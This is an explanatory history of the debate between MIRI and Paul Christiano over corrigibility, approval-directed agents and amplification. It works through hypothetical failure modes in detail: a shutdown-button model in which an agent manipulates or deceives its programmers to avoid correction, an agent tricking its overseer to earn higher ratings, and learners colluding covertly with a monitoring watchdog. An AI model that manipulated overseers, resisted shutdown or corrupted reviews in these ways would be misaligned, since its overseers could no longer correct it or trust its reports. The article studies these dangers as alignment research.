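# The disagreement between MIRI and Paul Christiano over approval-directed and amplified AI, 2014 to 2026

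## The problem both sides were trying to solve

AI alignment is the problem of building powerful AI systems that pursue what their makers and users intend. Two early lines of work on it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and from Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data. In 2014 Christiano proposed an AI that takes whichever action its human supervisor would rate most highly. Over the next three years he added ways to make that supervisor a better judge, mainly by letting a person consult many copies of an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known researchers, doubted that this could work. The two sides have argued about it ever since, with long pauses, though they started with much the same view of the danger from powerful AI.

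### Why an AI with a wrong goal may resist correction

Someone who wants a clean office will find it hard to specify that goal for a machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. Its owners can easily fix this by switching it off and changing the program.

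In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), including Yudkowsky, asked what happens when an AI is intelligent enough to anticipate that its programmers will try to correct it. They considered a goal-directed agent, an AI that chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome it is trying to bring about, as a chess program picks a move because it expects the move to lead to checkmate. Suppose the agent has a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and acts to make the expected score as high as possible. It then discovers that its programmers meant to install a different function, U\*. It can let them correct it and then work toward U\*, or it can stop them and keep working toward U. The agent uses U to compare these futures, so it almost always prefers the second. While the programmers are still stronger than the agent, deceiving them serves it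 better than openly resisting. Knowing what the programmers wanted doesn't change the agent's choice, because U gives their wishes no weight.

This agent lacks corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to keep its overseers informed. For example, a corrigible household robot that found its off switch broken would tell its owner. Soares and colleagues also require that a corrigible AI not manipulate its programmers and that any successor it builds be corrigible.

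The paper uses a toy case to show why this is hard to engineer. An agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function covers normal work, and another gives the agent utility *c* for shutting down after a press. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 100, the chance of a press is 50%, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% by giving up 1 unit of utility to persuade the programmers.

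With *c* at 0, honesty has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and manipulation has 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, so the agent manipulates. In general it does so whenever

δ(*v* − *c*) > *p*χ,

where χ is the cost of manipulating, *v* is the value of normal work after paying that cost, *p* is the chance that the programmers would have left the button alone anyway, and δ is the increase in that chance. Raising *c* to 200 reverses the incentive. Now the agent gains from a press, and it might do something harmful on purpose to provoke one. Setting *c* to exactly 100 removes both temptations, since manipulation then yields 99.1 and honesty 100. But an agent that is indifferent to its button has no reason to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a satisfactory function and knew of none that met them all.

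They also rejected the obvious patch, a penalty for deception. The agent would still benefit if the programmers held a false belief, and would search for ways to cause it that the code didn't define as "deception". They thought something had gone wrong if people built a machine that ran such a search, even if the search failed. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

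All of this applies to agents that maximize a utility function over outcomes. Christiano accepted that such an agent would work against its users if given a wrong goal. His post *Approval directed agents* begins by observing that most thinking about AI safety had assumed goal-directed machines, and that other kinds were possible.

### MIRI's case for theory first

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was a research fellow there. Soares became its executive director in June 2015, six months after he and his colleague Benja Fallenstein set out the institute's research plan in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial ones, and how to make the agent help its programmers fix the mistakes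 they were bound to make. Most of the open problems they listed concern the first question. The research became known as agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning, decisions and goals in idealized agents.

They started with idealized agents because testing would not be enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio antenna to pick up oscillations from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board with only the features the experimenters thought relevant would never have revealed this. A superintelligent system would find far stranger solutions, and one bad surprise could be catastrophic. So its designers would need to know, before switching it on, why it should behave well in untested situations.

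Chess was the model for that kind of knowledge. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, and engineers took another 46 years to build a practical program that could beat the world champion. But they knew from Shannon's idea what their shortcuts were approximating.

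In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) proposed choosing problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody could write the program, even with such a simple aim. The known brute-force methods treat each hypothesis about the world as a black box that predicts the machine's next observation. To make diamond, the program would have to find the carbon atoms within its model of the world, and still find them after the model changes to represent atoms as made of smaller things. MIRI argued that if researchers can't solve this even with unlimited computing power, they are still missing basic concepts.

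The agenda concedes that practice came before theory in many fields, but argues that where mistakes can be fatal, it is "crucial that the theory come first". This argument for prudence leaves open whether anyone could finish the theory in time. MIRI did not need to settle that question in 2014 because it did not assume that powerful AI was close. It expected the work to be useful whether it took ten years or a hundred. Yudkowsky (2015) likewise wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean expecting it soon.

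*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) added a second agenda to MIRI's work on ideal agents, with eight research areas about learning systems.

### Christiano's starting point

Christiano had contributed to this work himself. A revised version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), cites a technical report he wrote for MIRI and a paper on cooperation between programs that he wrote with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others. According to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him, Christiano finished a doctorate in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center.

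In his early writings, Christiano called the subject "AI control", a phrase he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He switched to "alignment" in 2017, and researchers now mostly use "AI control" for containing an AI whose aims they do not trust. By his definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who secretly prefers oranges has made a mistake, but it is still aligned.

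MIRI asked what an ideal agent would look like, while Christiano took as given the AI that other people were going to build. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) stated the goal as taking any AI design that works and producing an aligned version that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the underlying techniques improve. This requirement, called competitiveness, means that a safe AI should cost little more and perform little worse than the unsafe AI others could build. If the safe version of a trading program needed ten times the computing power, for instance, many firms would run the unsafe one. According to the slides, without competitive alignment there is an incentive to skimp, unaligned AI gains influence, and the world is left with a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how far the safe version lags.

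Christiano defended working on foreseeable techniques in another early post, *A possible stance for AI control research*. He argued that researchers can test their ideas on existing systems, and that their work matters most if powerful AI comes soon, because if it comes late, a larger and better-informed community will have redone the work. He looked for "scalable" methods, which would keep working as AI grew more capable. A system that depends on users understanding and grading its behavior after the fact may work well now but fail later, when users can no longer understand what it does.

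Christiano concedes in the post that future AI might look nothing like present AI, and that some theory may have to develop in sequence, so that adding people cannot make up for a late start. He also reports an objection he had heard, that a researcher who had followed his advice decades earlier would have worked on controlling expert systems, the rule-based programs of that period, and that the work would be of little use today. He replied that such work still sounded good to him compared with an equal head start on foundational questions, and admitted that he could not identify the source of the disagreement.

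Judging by the agenda, MIRI and Christiano disagreed about the prospects for aligning messy AI systems, rather than about whether people would build messy or elegant ones. Soares and Fallenstein allow that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but add that people would be unlikely to succeed in aligning them. Christiano thought nobody had shown this, and that the natural thing to look for was an aligned version of such a system.

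### The question that kept returning

Christiano's proposals center on an overseer, a person, possibly assisted by AI, whose ratings guide or train the agent. For example, a doctor who grades a diagnostic program's suggestions is its overseer. MIRI doubted such arrangements from early on, warning in a note to its 2015 post that correct behavior in a highly intelligent system will not always reduce to maximizing a reward signal controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor. Christiano had already raised a related worry. One of his main concerns in *Approval directed agents* was whether such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, though he called himself cautiously optimistic. The objection took many forms over the following years, but the central question was whether a system limited to what its overseer approves can do enough to matter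 and, if it can, whether it is still safe.

The two sides had different standards for how capable a safe AI needed to be. Christiano wanted it to be competitive, meaning nearly as good as the unsafe one, so that few people would have a reason to build the unsafe one. MIRI hoped, according to its *Why AI Safety?*, that projects with powerful AI would avert major AI disasters while humanity matured enough to make lasting decisions. Yudkowsky calls the decisive step a pivotal act, a one-time action, made possible by AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. An example would be using an AI to design machines that disable the specialized chips every other project depends on. On this view, an AI too weak to make such an act possible does not reduce the danger, however well it behaves. Soares later complained, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, that people take "AI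 safety" to mean that a safe but useless machine would count as winning.

The other half of the question, whether a capable system would still be safe, depends largely on what training produces. Inner misalignment is when a trained system pursues a different aim from the one its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, and humans invented contraception. Both sides were using this comparison before the term existed. Soares and Fallenstein used it to show that a mind can understand what the process that made it was "for" and still not care. Christiano used it to warn that an agent that earned high approval in every test might not keep seeking approval afterwards. He added that any method of giving an AI a particular goal had the same problem, and he thought it unlikely, though possible, that people would create a whole agent by blind search.

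Strengthening the overseer with AI assistance makes this problem more pressing, because the overseer then consists partly of trained systems. In MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that no AI problem can be safely handed to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers. They also wrote that early smarter-than-human systems could take over much of the design work, if people could trust the research those systems did. Christiano tried to establish that trust step by step, starting with machines weak enough to check.

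The main exchanges were these:

- **October 2014:** MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces *Corrigibility*.
- **December 2014:** MIRI releases its technical agenda, with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) as the announcement. Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents dates from the same year.
- **2015 to 2017:** Christiano develops ways of making the overseer stronger.
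- **2018:** Yudkowsky publishes his objections to amplification, and Christiano replies.
- **Late 2021:** MIRI publishes a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky debates Christiano and others.
- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky lists his reasons for expecting AI to be lethal, and Christiano answers with points of agreement and disagreement.
- **2023 to 2026:** Both sides restate their positions on safety and competitiveness as AI systems grow more capable.

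## 2014: an agent that does what its overseer would approve

In December 2014, Christiano published *Approval directed agents*, which proposed an alternative to goal-directed AI. It describes an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to be present, because Arthur relies on predictions of his ratings.

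Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year later, gives the rule as a formula. (Arbital was a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, where he and Yudkowsky both wrote.) The agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

V(*a*) = how good the operator would judge *a* to be after reflection.

A goal-directed agent instead maximizes a utility function U over outcomes. Suppose an AI that keeps a shop's accounts could raise profits by forging a supplier's signature. If U measures profit and the forgery is likely to work, the goal-directed version forges the signature. The approval-directed version does so only if the shopkeeper, on reflection, would call that a good action. Consequences still count, but only as far as Hugh can foresee them, because he is supposed to give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better.

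### Why rate actions and not outcomes

Hugh needs much less knowledge to judge an AI's next action than to judge a possible future. To say how good the next billion years would be, he would have to settle what he values and know more than humanity yet knows, whereas to guide the AI's next action he needs to know only what the AI knows. In Christiano's example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

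The rule also locks in few decisions. Christiano feared that a goal-directed AI, which would not correct a wrong goal, might also never correct a bad decision theory, bad prior beliefs or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent needs no fixed position on any of these. In an unforeseen case, it does whatever Hugh would approve of, which may include changing its own design or its overseer.

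This was an argument against MIRI's plan to work out a theory of rational agency first. Christiano argued that a proof that a system really chooses actions that maximize V would inspire roughly as much confidence as the same proof for a suitable U. He also argued that mistakes about decision theory would do less harm under V, because Hugh would reject their repugnant consequences. Some people hoped that a clear theory of agency would itself suggest algorithms that work well and are easy to analyze, but Christiano called that a "long shot".

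He also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If an apathetic Hugh would rate actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and someone soon notices. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has reason to hide the mistake. The case is weaker if the builders accidentally specify a different overseer with its own aims, because that overseer would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, to keep him from fixing the bug. Christiano thought a botched attempt to specify Hugh was unlikely to produce another mind as capable as Hugh.

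Christiano thought corrigibility followed almost immediately from approval-direction. If a user has firmly told the agent to turn off, but the agent calculates that it could serve the user better by staying on, it still shuts down as long as the user would approve of its doing so. The shutdown-button problem does not arise in its original form, because no fixed utility function competes with the user's wishes. Christiano admitted that this does little to explain how a reasoner could recognize its own flaws, since it leaves that problem to the overseer.

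### Ratings that have not been given yet

Christiano considered the worry that Arthur, because it acts on predicted ratings, might have a reason to influence the ratings Hugh gives. He addressed it for the hardest version of his proposal, in which Arthur learns what approval means purely from examples. At each step *T*, Arthur predicts a rating approval*ₜ*(*a*) for every action *a* and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh may rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur then updates its model.

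Christiano compared this agent, Arthur, with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes reward with unlimited computing power. A clever enough Arthur will learn that "approval" refers to whatever its overseer, Hugh, later types in, just as AIXI learns where its reward comes from. AIXI then has a reason to seize control of the source of its reward, but Christiano wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgments.

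For example, Arthur could either wait or show Hugh a message that tricks him into giving high ratings.

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh once tricked |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trick Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A reward maximizer compares the reward it would receive after each action. Waiting leaves Hugh as he is and earns 0.6, while tricking him earns 1.0, so it tricks him. Arthur makes a single prediction about whether the Hugh who does the rating will have been tricked, and uses it for both actions. If it predicts a 10% chance that he will have been, waiting has an expected rating of 0.61 and tricking him 0.19, so Arthur waits.

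This protection can fail. With these numbers, if Arthur thinks it more than 62.5% likely that Hugh will be tricked, the ranking of its options reverses, and Arthur tricks him because it expected to. Christiano noted that the predicted ratings depend on Arthur's predictions about itself. He also described an outsider who enters false ratings. Arthur's expectation of those ratings changes its behavior, which gives the outsider the chance to enter them. Christiano thought this version was much better than AIXI but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

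Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, made a more general case for the idea in 2018, which Steven Byrnes (2026) recounts in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA is the amplification method that Christiano added later). An agent that tries to get a person to rate it well in the future may brainwash that person. If the person as he is now evaluates the plan, a plan to brainwash him scores badly. Byrnes sees something similar in people. Someone who takes pride in honesty, and admires a friend who values it, usually won't trick the friend into thinking he is honest, because he can already imagine what the friend would think of the plan.

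An AI might consider billions of plans, too many for any person to inspect, so a learned model of the overseer has to inspect them instead. Demski therefore asked what happens when the model's judgments differ from the real overseer's. Byrnes thinks the idea of an approval-directed agent is worth saving but has no plan for building one.

### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Christiano concluded that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less capable of the two. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. If Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins twenty moves later, but Hugh would still call it a blunder after hours of thought, Arthur plays something else. Byrnes illustrates the same limit with an AI meant to invent nanotechnology. Its most promising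 plan may rest on physical concepts its overseer has never heard of, in which case neither the overseer nor a faithful model of the overseer could evaluate it.

Christiano thought the limit was less severe than it sounds. Since the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can take far longer over a decision than he could in practice, with the help of computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he might judge which line of play Arthur should examine next and leave the final move to the search. If Arthur makes billions of such choices each second and Hugh would have thought carefully about every one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

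Chess suits this argument well because games end with a clear result, so a person can learn which ways of searching work. It is harder to know which small steps lead to good economic policy, and Christiano did not demonstrate that steps Hugh approves of would add up to better policy decisions than Hugh could make himself.

Christiano's main answer was to improve the overseer and the agent together. A simple version of Arthur with a simple overseer could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates, or act as the overseer of a more powerful successor. Each change would be small, and increasingly capable assistants would help make it. He expected the process to reach the desired result if the early overseers approved of handing over to stronger ones and could recognize a real improvement. He developed this idea into amplification over the next three years.

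If the overseer fell behind anyway, Christiano expected Arthur to be less useful but not dangerous. Arthur would have intelligence it could not apply, and people could fix that by trial and error. MIRI's later complaint that a safe but weak AI does not solve the problem applies to this outcome.

### A bridge that may collapse

The rule also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to everything else. Crossing gets the 1 if the bridge will hold, and staying gets it if the bridge will collapse, so crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying 0.01. Arthur crosses, because a fatal mistake and a wasted afternoon both get a 0.

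One remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew, approving of crossing only if Arthur had good reason to think the bridge safe. The other is for Hugh to use the whole scale, with a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that falls and a small penalty for too much caution. Christiano gave no graded ratings, but suppose for illustration that a safe crossing earns 1, staying earns 0.995 and a collapse earns 0. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing is worth 0.99 on average, which is less than 0.995, so Arthur stays. He crosses only when the chance of collapse is below 0.5%, a threshold set by Hugh's penalty for caution.

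Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies. This is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it has considered. Christiano added that when much is at stake, Hugh should sometimes have Arthur consult him in person even when it believes it already knows the answer, because it may be wrong.

### Goals inside the predictor

Predicting Hugh may require planning. Arthur might run a calculation because the result would help it guess Hugh's rating. The approval-directed agent would then contain a goal-directed process, which could bring back the familiar dangers. Christiano called this probably the most important question for further research.

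His answer was internal approval-direction, in which Arthur would also choose its internal steps by approval. It would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Arthur can't choose every step this way, because checking for approval takes computation too. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs have the same limit. At the lowest level, they move data from one register to another because that is the next instruction, which a programmer chose earlier for its usefulness. He saw a use for the approach in his own work. He had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two optimization methods. He could instead have labeled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice and request more examples when needed.

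By 2015 Christiano distinguished two ways of organizing the inside of such an agent. The agent could make every internal decision based on its effect on V(*a*), the score of the action it finally takes, or each internal decision *i* could have its own score V*ᵢ*, which ranks the options at that step as V ranks actions. He preferred separate scores where engineers could build them. But he did not think using V(*a*) for everything was very dangerous, because a flaw in the agent's planning would have to cause irreversible trouble while the agent was choosing a single action.

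Internal approval-direction was also Christiano's answer to errors in Hugh's ratings. Hugh will sometimes overrate an action he doesn't understand, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find such actions. An internally approval-directed agent would have to reach them by steps Hugh approves of, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes. But Hugh can also misjudge a step, so this helps only to the extent that he understands Arthur's thinking better than the actions it produces.

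In 2014 Christiano doubted that a black-box search, which tries many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, could produce approval-directed agents. He thought there would be too little data on approval, and that the designers would have no control over how the chosen agent worked internally. He later came to think that such a search, or the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents.

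### From a hypothetical Hugh to a real one

The later posts replace the imagined Hugh with an operator who actually gives ratings. Christiano now preferred supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labeled. This meant he didn't have to define "the user" and "reflection" philosophically, and he thought it turned a very speculative scheme into one that programmers could write down immediately. The drawback was that it allowed much less reflection, perhaps a week of work by people with AI help.

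Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes the procedure. It assumes a powerful algorithm for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, and uses two learners, A and B.

1. Learner A proposes an action. In 99 cases out of 100, the system simply carries it out.
2. In the remaining case, learner B may challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system acts and B scores 0.
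3. If B does challenge, the operator examines the proposal with the help of further agents of the same kind. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
4. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Under this scoring, B's best strategy is to challenge only when it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree. A has to make every proposal good enough to survive a review, even though reviews are rare.

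Christiano would count the approach as a success if it could do any task that people could automate by other means, at a cost not much higher and in a way the operator would accept. If someone could train an AI to design a rocket to make more paperclips, an approval-directed agent should be able to design the rocket too. He named three conditions. The AI must be almost as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them, the operator must be able to judge those explanations with AI help, and the AI must not find ways to corrupt the review. Existing systems were far from meeting the first condition. Engineers could train a program to fly a drone by scoring its flights, but they could not easily train it to explain why a particular motor command was right.

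Christiano also worried about the condition on corrupted reviews. The system never carries out a proposal that the operator has scored, so A gains nothing from the proposal's effects in the world. But A could still gain from a proposal that distorts the operator's judgment when she reads it. Christiano acknowledged that some safety researchers considered this a fatal flaw. In an earlier version, a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program filtered everything the operator read. He removed it when he realized that the learners might communicate with it covertly, and called the episode a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

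### Yudkowsky's comments

Christiano later grouped his proposal with two related ideas, agents that imitate what the user would tell them to do and agents that learn the user's short-term preferences. In another Arbital post, he called all three "act-based", a term he credited to Yudkowsky, and argued that they tolerate error. Even a vague understanding of people, he argued, is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. He compared the behaviors that are good enough to a huge crater with the right behavior at its center. In his view, an agent anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, and this will eventually correct its remaining errors.

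According to Christiano's comment under the post, Yudkowsky objected that a system that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get their utility function slightly wrong. It might then kill them because that followed from its mistaken version of their values. Christiano was "not impressed", because any human would find this a comically bad prediction. He allowed that it might look bad only because humans are good at predicting humans.

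Another commenter, Ryan Carey, distinguished sampling from optimizing. If an agent samples from the things people normally do, most near misses will be harmless. But suppose the predictor wrongly gives a perfect score to one disastrous action in a million. An agent that samples will almost never choose that action, while an agent that searches all million for the highest score will. An approval-directed agent picks the highest-scoring action, so the crater argument alone does not show that it is safe.

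The longest exchange was beneath Arbital's page *Task-directed AGI*. It concerned AIs that carry out orders of limited scope, which Bostrom calls genies. Yudkowsky favored a genie that avoids needless side effects and reports the large effects it expects, so that people can check them. He thought such an AI could make a burrito without predicting what humanity would think of AI burrito-making in the long run. Christiano doubted that it could avoid harm without predicting what its user would count as harm, and he thought that asking a person at every important decision would soon become impractical.

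He compared any genie that is safe when it consults people with a "pseudo-genie" version of it, which consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of their answer. He claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it made a wrong prediction. He also claimed that, with sensible users, a wrong prediction would cause a catastrophe only if it looked obviously and badly wrong.

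In a comment dated 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim, but expected that most genies worth building could not predict people accurately enough at critical moments. On the stronger claim, he asked who would find the mistake obvious. In his example, a person can see inside ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the tenth does too, but it holds white balls and the person is astonished at the error. Small errors could also accumulate. If users make a vital remark in one of every hundred rounds of orders, a system that always predicts the most likely response will be right 99% of the time but will omit the remark every time.

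Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that Christiano had not shown that only a prediction error could make an approval-directed agent kill its users. The agent's search might turn up an extreme proposal that would kill them, and the agent might correctly predict that they would approve it by mistake. He wrote that a precise design that did useful, decisive things and killed nobody unless it got a fact wrong would already solve the problem in principle.

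Christiano argued that wrong predictions about people "don't look malignant". He thought an error would cause a catastrophe only if it produced an AI that competently pursued some alien goal, and he saw no reason why a misjudged preference would do that. He conceded that something might go wrong if a system optimized its plans to get past the model that flags objectionable ones, but he thought a sensible design would never do this. Yudkowsky expected optimization of this kind to appear somewhere in any powerful system. He compared the task to building a space shuttle that one cold O-ring could destroy, and suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that seemingly minor flaws would prove fatal.

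Christiano hoped to turn nearly all of these difficulties into learning problems and then find out by experiment which were hard. In a reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky doubted that experiments could answer that question in time. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could expect greater predictive power to fix them, and if they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the tests had not covered the situation that mattered. Yudkowsky also put more weight on understanding how a system works before relying on it, but he did not oppose trying both approaches in parallel.

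## 2015 to 2017: making the overseer stronger

An approval-directed agent is limited by how well its overseer can judge its actions. Christiano had suggested in 2014 that the overseer and the agent could improve together, and over the next three years he worked out how. People already become more capable by delegating, as a chief executive does with a large staff. If an AI could do the work of a decent assistant, one person could run many copies at once, and the group might be able to judge a more capable AI than the person could alone. Christiano called this step amplification.

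Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), which summarizes the scheme Christiano arrived at, starts from a trade-off in how engineers train AI. They can reward a system for the eventual consequences of its actions, and it may then find strategies no person would think of. But if the reward is even slightly wrong, the highest-scoring strategy could be disastrous. Engineers can instead train the system narrowly, to copy an expert or take steps that a person rates as reasonable. This keeps its behavior close to familiar human behavior, but also limits it to roughly human ability. Christiano hoped that repeated amplification would let narrow training produce abilities far beyond any person's.

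### The loop

Call the person H and the agent after *n* rounds of training A[*n*]. Each round has two steps.

1. H works on a task with many copies of A[*n*], splitting it into parts, handing them out and combining the results. This group, written Amplify(H, A[*n*]), is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than H or A[*n*] would alone.
2. Engineers train a new agent to do quickly what the group does slowly. This is distillation, and it produces A[*n*+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[*n*])).

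In Cotra's example, H is a personal assistant. One copy of the agent finds a time for the client's weekly meeting, another decides what to order for lunch, and another balances the budget. H combines the answers. In the next round H has better helpers, because each copy can now do alone what H and a team did before.

Cotra assumes that A[0] is almost as good as a person. One reader called this misleading, noting that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. The loop can start from an untrained agent, since H can ignore useless helpers and do all the work at first. The first distilled agent then learns from H.

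Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Its neural network quickly suggests moves, and a slower tree search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue and find better moves. Training the network to predict the search's choices then makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to amplification, and the training to distillation. But the search in Go is a fixed algorithm, whereas H has to decide how to divide each new task. Go also has rules that determine who won, a difference that Yudkowsky discussed in 2018.

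### One question through two rounds

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano imagines a human, H, who has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. H's agent can't answer the question directly, so H asks it how to measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a liter of water. The agent gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and H answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

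To extend the example, suppose H always has time for three questions, and someone wants to know which of four powders dissolves best: salt, sugar, baking soda or Epsom salts. With A[0], H would need five questions, one about how to measure solubility and one about each powder, so he would run out of time. But he can compare any two powders, since that takes only three questions. Engineers collect many such comparisons and use them to train A[1], which can compare two powders by itself.

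In the second round, H asks A[1] whether salt or sugar dissolves better, and it answers sugar. He asks about baking soda and Epsom salts, and it answers Epsom salts. He uses his last question to compare sugar with Epsom salts and reports that sugar dissolves best of the four. After another distillation, A[2] can answer the original question at once.

| Who answers | Best of two powders | Best of four powders |
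|---|---|---|
| A[0] | Cannot answer | Cannot answer |
| H with A[0] | Three questions | Would need five |
| A[1] | Answers at once | Cannot answer |
| H with A[1] | One question | Three questions |
| A[2] | Answers at once | Answers at once |

In the second round, H had to see how to divide the question but did not have to look up any solubilities. Dividing it is easy here, but may be very hard with a question about economic policy, for example.

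### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano described what the process would become if it could go on forever and every copy were perfect. H has a machine that answers any question exactly as H would if H had the machine. So H consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky had suggested. In symbols,

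HCH(*Q*) = H's answer to question *Q* when he can put further questions to HCH.

Nobody could build such a machine. Christiano wanted a precise definition of a person's considered judgment, and HCH was the best he had, though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH turned the vague "after reflection" of 2014 into something researchers could analyze.

The appendix to *Capability amplification* connects HCH to the loop. If the starting agent does nothing, amplifying it gives H working alone, amplifying that gives H with helpers who each work alone, and every further round adds a layer. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit very similar to HCH. If each person has two helpers, A[*n*] imitates a group of 2*ⁿ* − 1 people, so ten rounds produce an agent that imitates a group of 1,023.

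The limit also tests the method, because no number of rounds can achieve what the limit cannot. Christiano asked whether people who each work for one day, and have never learned calculus, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. If nobody could learn the theory in a day, the group would have to write clear sentences about a theory that no member understood, with the understanding spread over many people. He thought this "sounds like a hard problem" and suggested testing it with human teams.

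He called a barrier of this kind an obstruction, a line between weaker and stronger agents that amplification can't cross. Learning what people value might be another, because a day of conversation may be too short for it. He did not think this one mattered much, since an agent that knew only the basics of what people want could still keep up with its competitors, stay under human control and learn the rest later.

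### ALBA

Christiano's first explicit scheme for training such a system was ALBA, from early 2016. H first trains an agent to take whichever actions would get the best immediate feedback from him. The agent decides no better than H, because he defines the feedback, but it decides faster. Copies of this agent, possibly together with H, then form a slower system that decides better than H or a single agent. That system gives the feedback for training the next agent.

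ALBA had gaps that Christiano treated as separate research problems. People can review only a small share of an agent's actions, so the agent has to learn from occasional feedback. Someone has to search for the rare inputs on which it would do something terrible, and train it on those. The overseer also has to know enough about how the agent chose an action to notice what is wrong with that action. Amplification seemed less tractable to him than his other problems, and he recommended it to philosophically inclined researchers.

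The scheme also covers only the parts of an AI that learn. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), Jessica Taylor, who had recently left MIRI, considered kinds of AI that it would leave out. Cotra's version assumes that someone else makes components such as search and logic safe. Christiano thought learning alone could produce a whole AI. He considered this more likely than any other single possibility, but still not likely.

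### Imitation and approval

Distillation can work in two ways, and later critics of amplification treat them differently. In training by imitation, the new agent learns to give the answer that H and his helpers would give, and they don't need to judge anything. In training by approval, as in ALBA, the new agent proposes an answer, the group rates it, and the agent learns to propose whatever gets the highest rating.

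Suppose H's team can write a decent summary of a legal contract. An imitator learns to write summaries like theirs. An agent trained on the team's ratings may write a better one than the team could, since people can often recognize quality they can't produce. But it may also learn that the team rates confident prose highly and overlooks missing clauses. Training an imitator doesn't reward it for finding such weaknesses, although it may copy the team's own mistakes.

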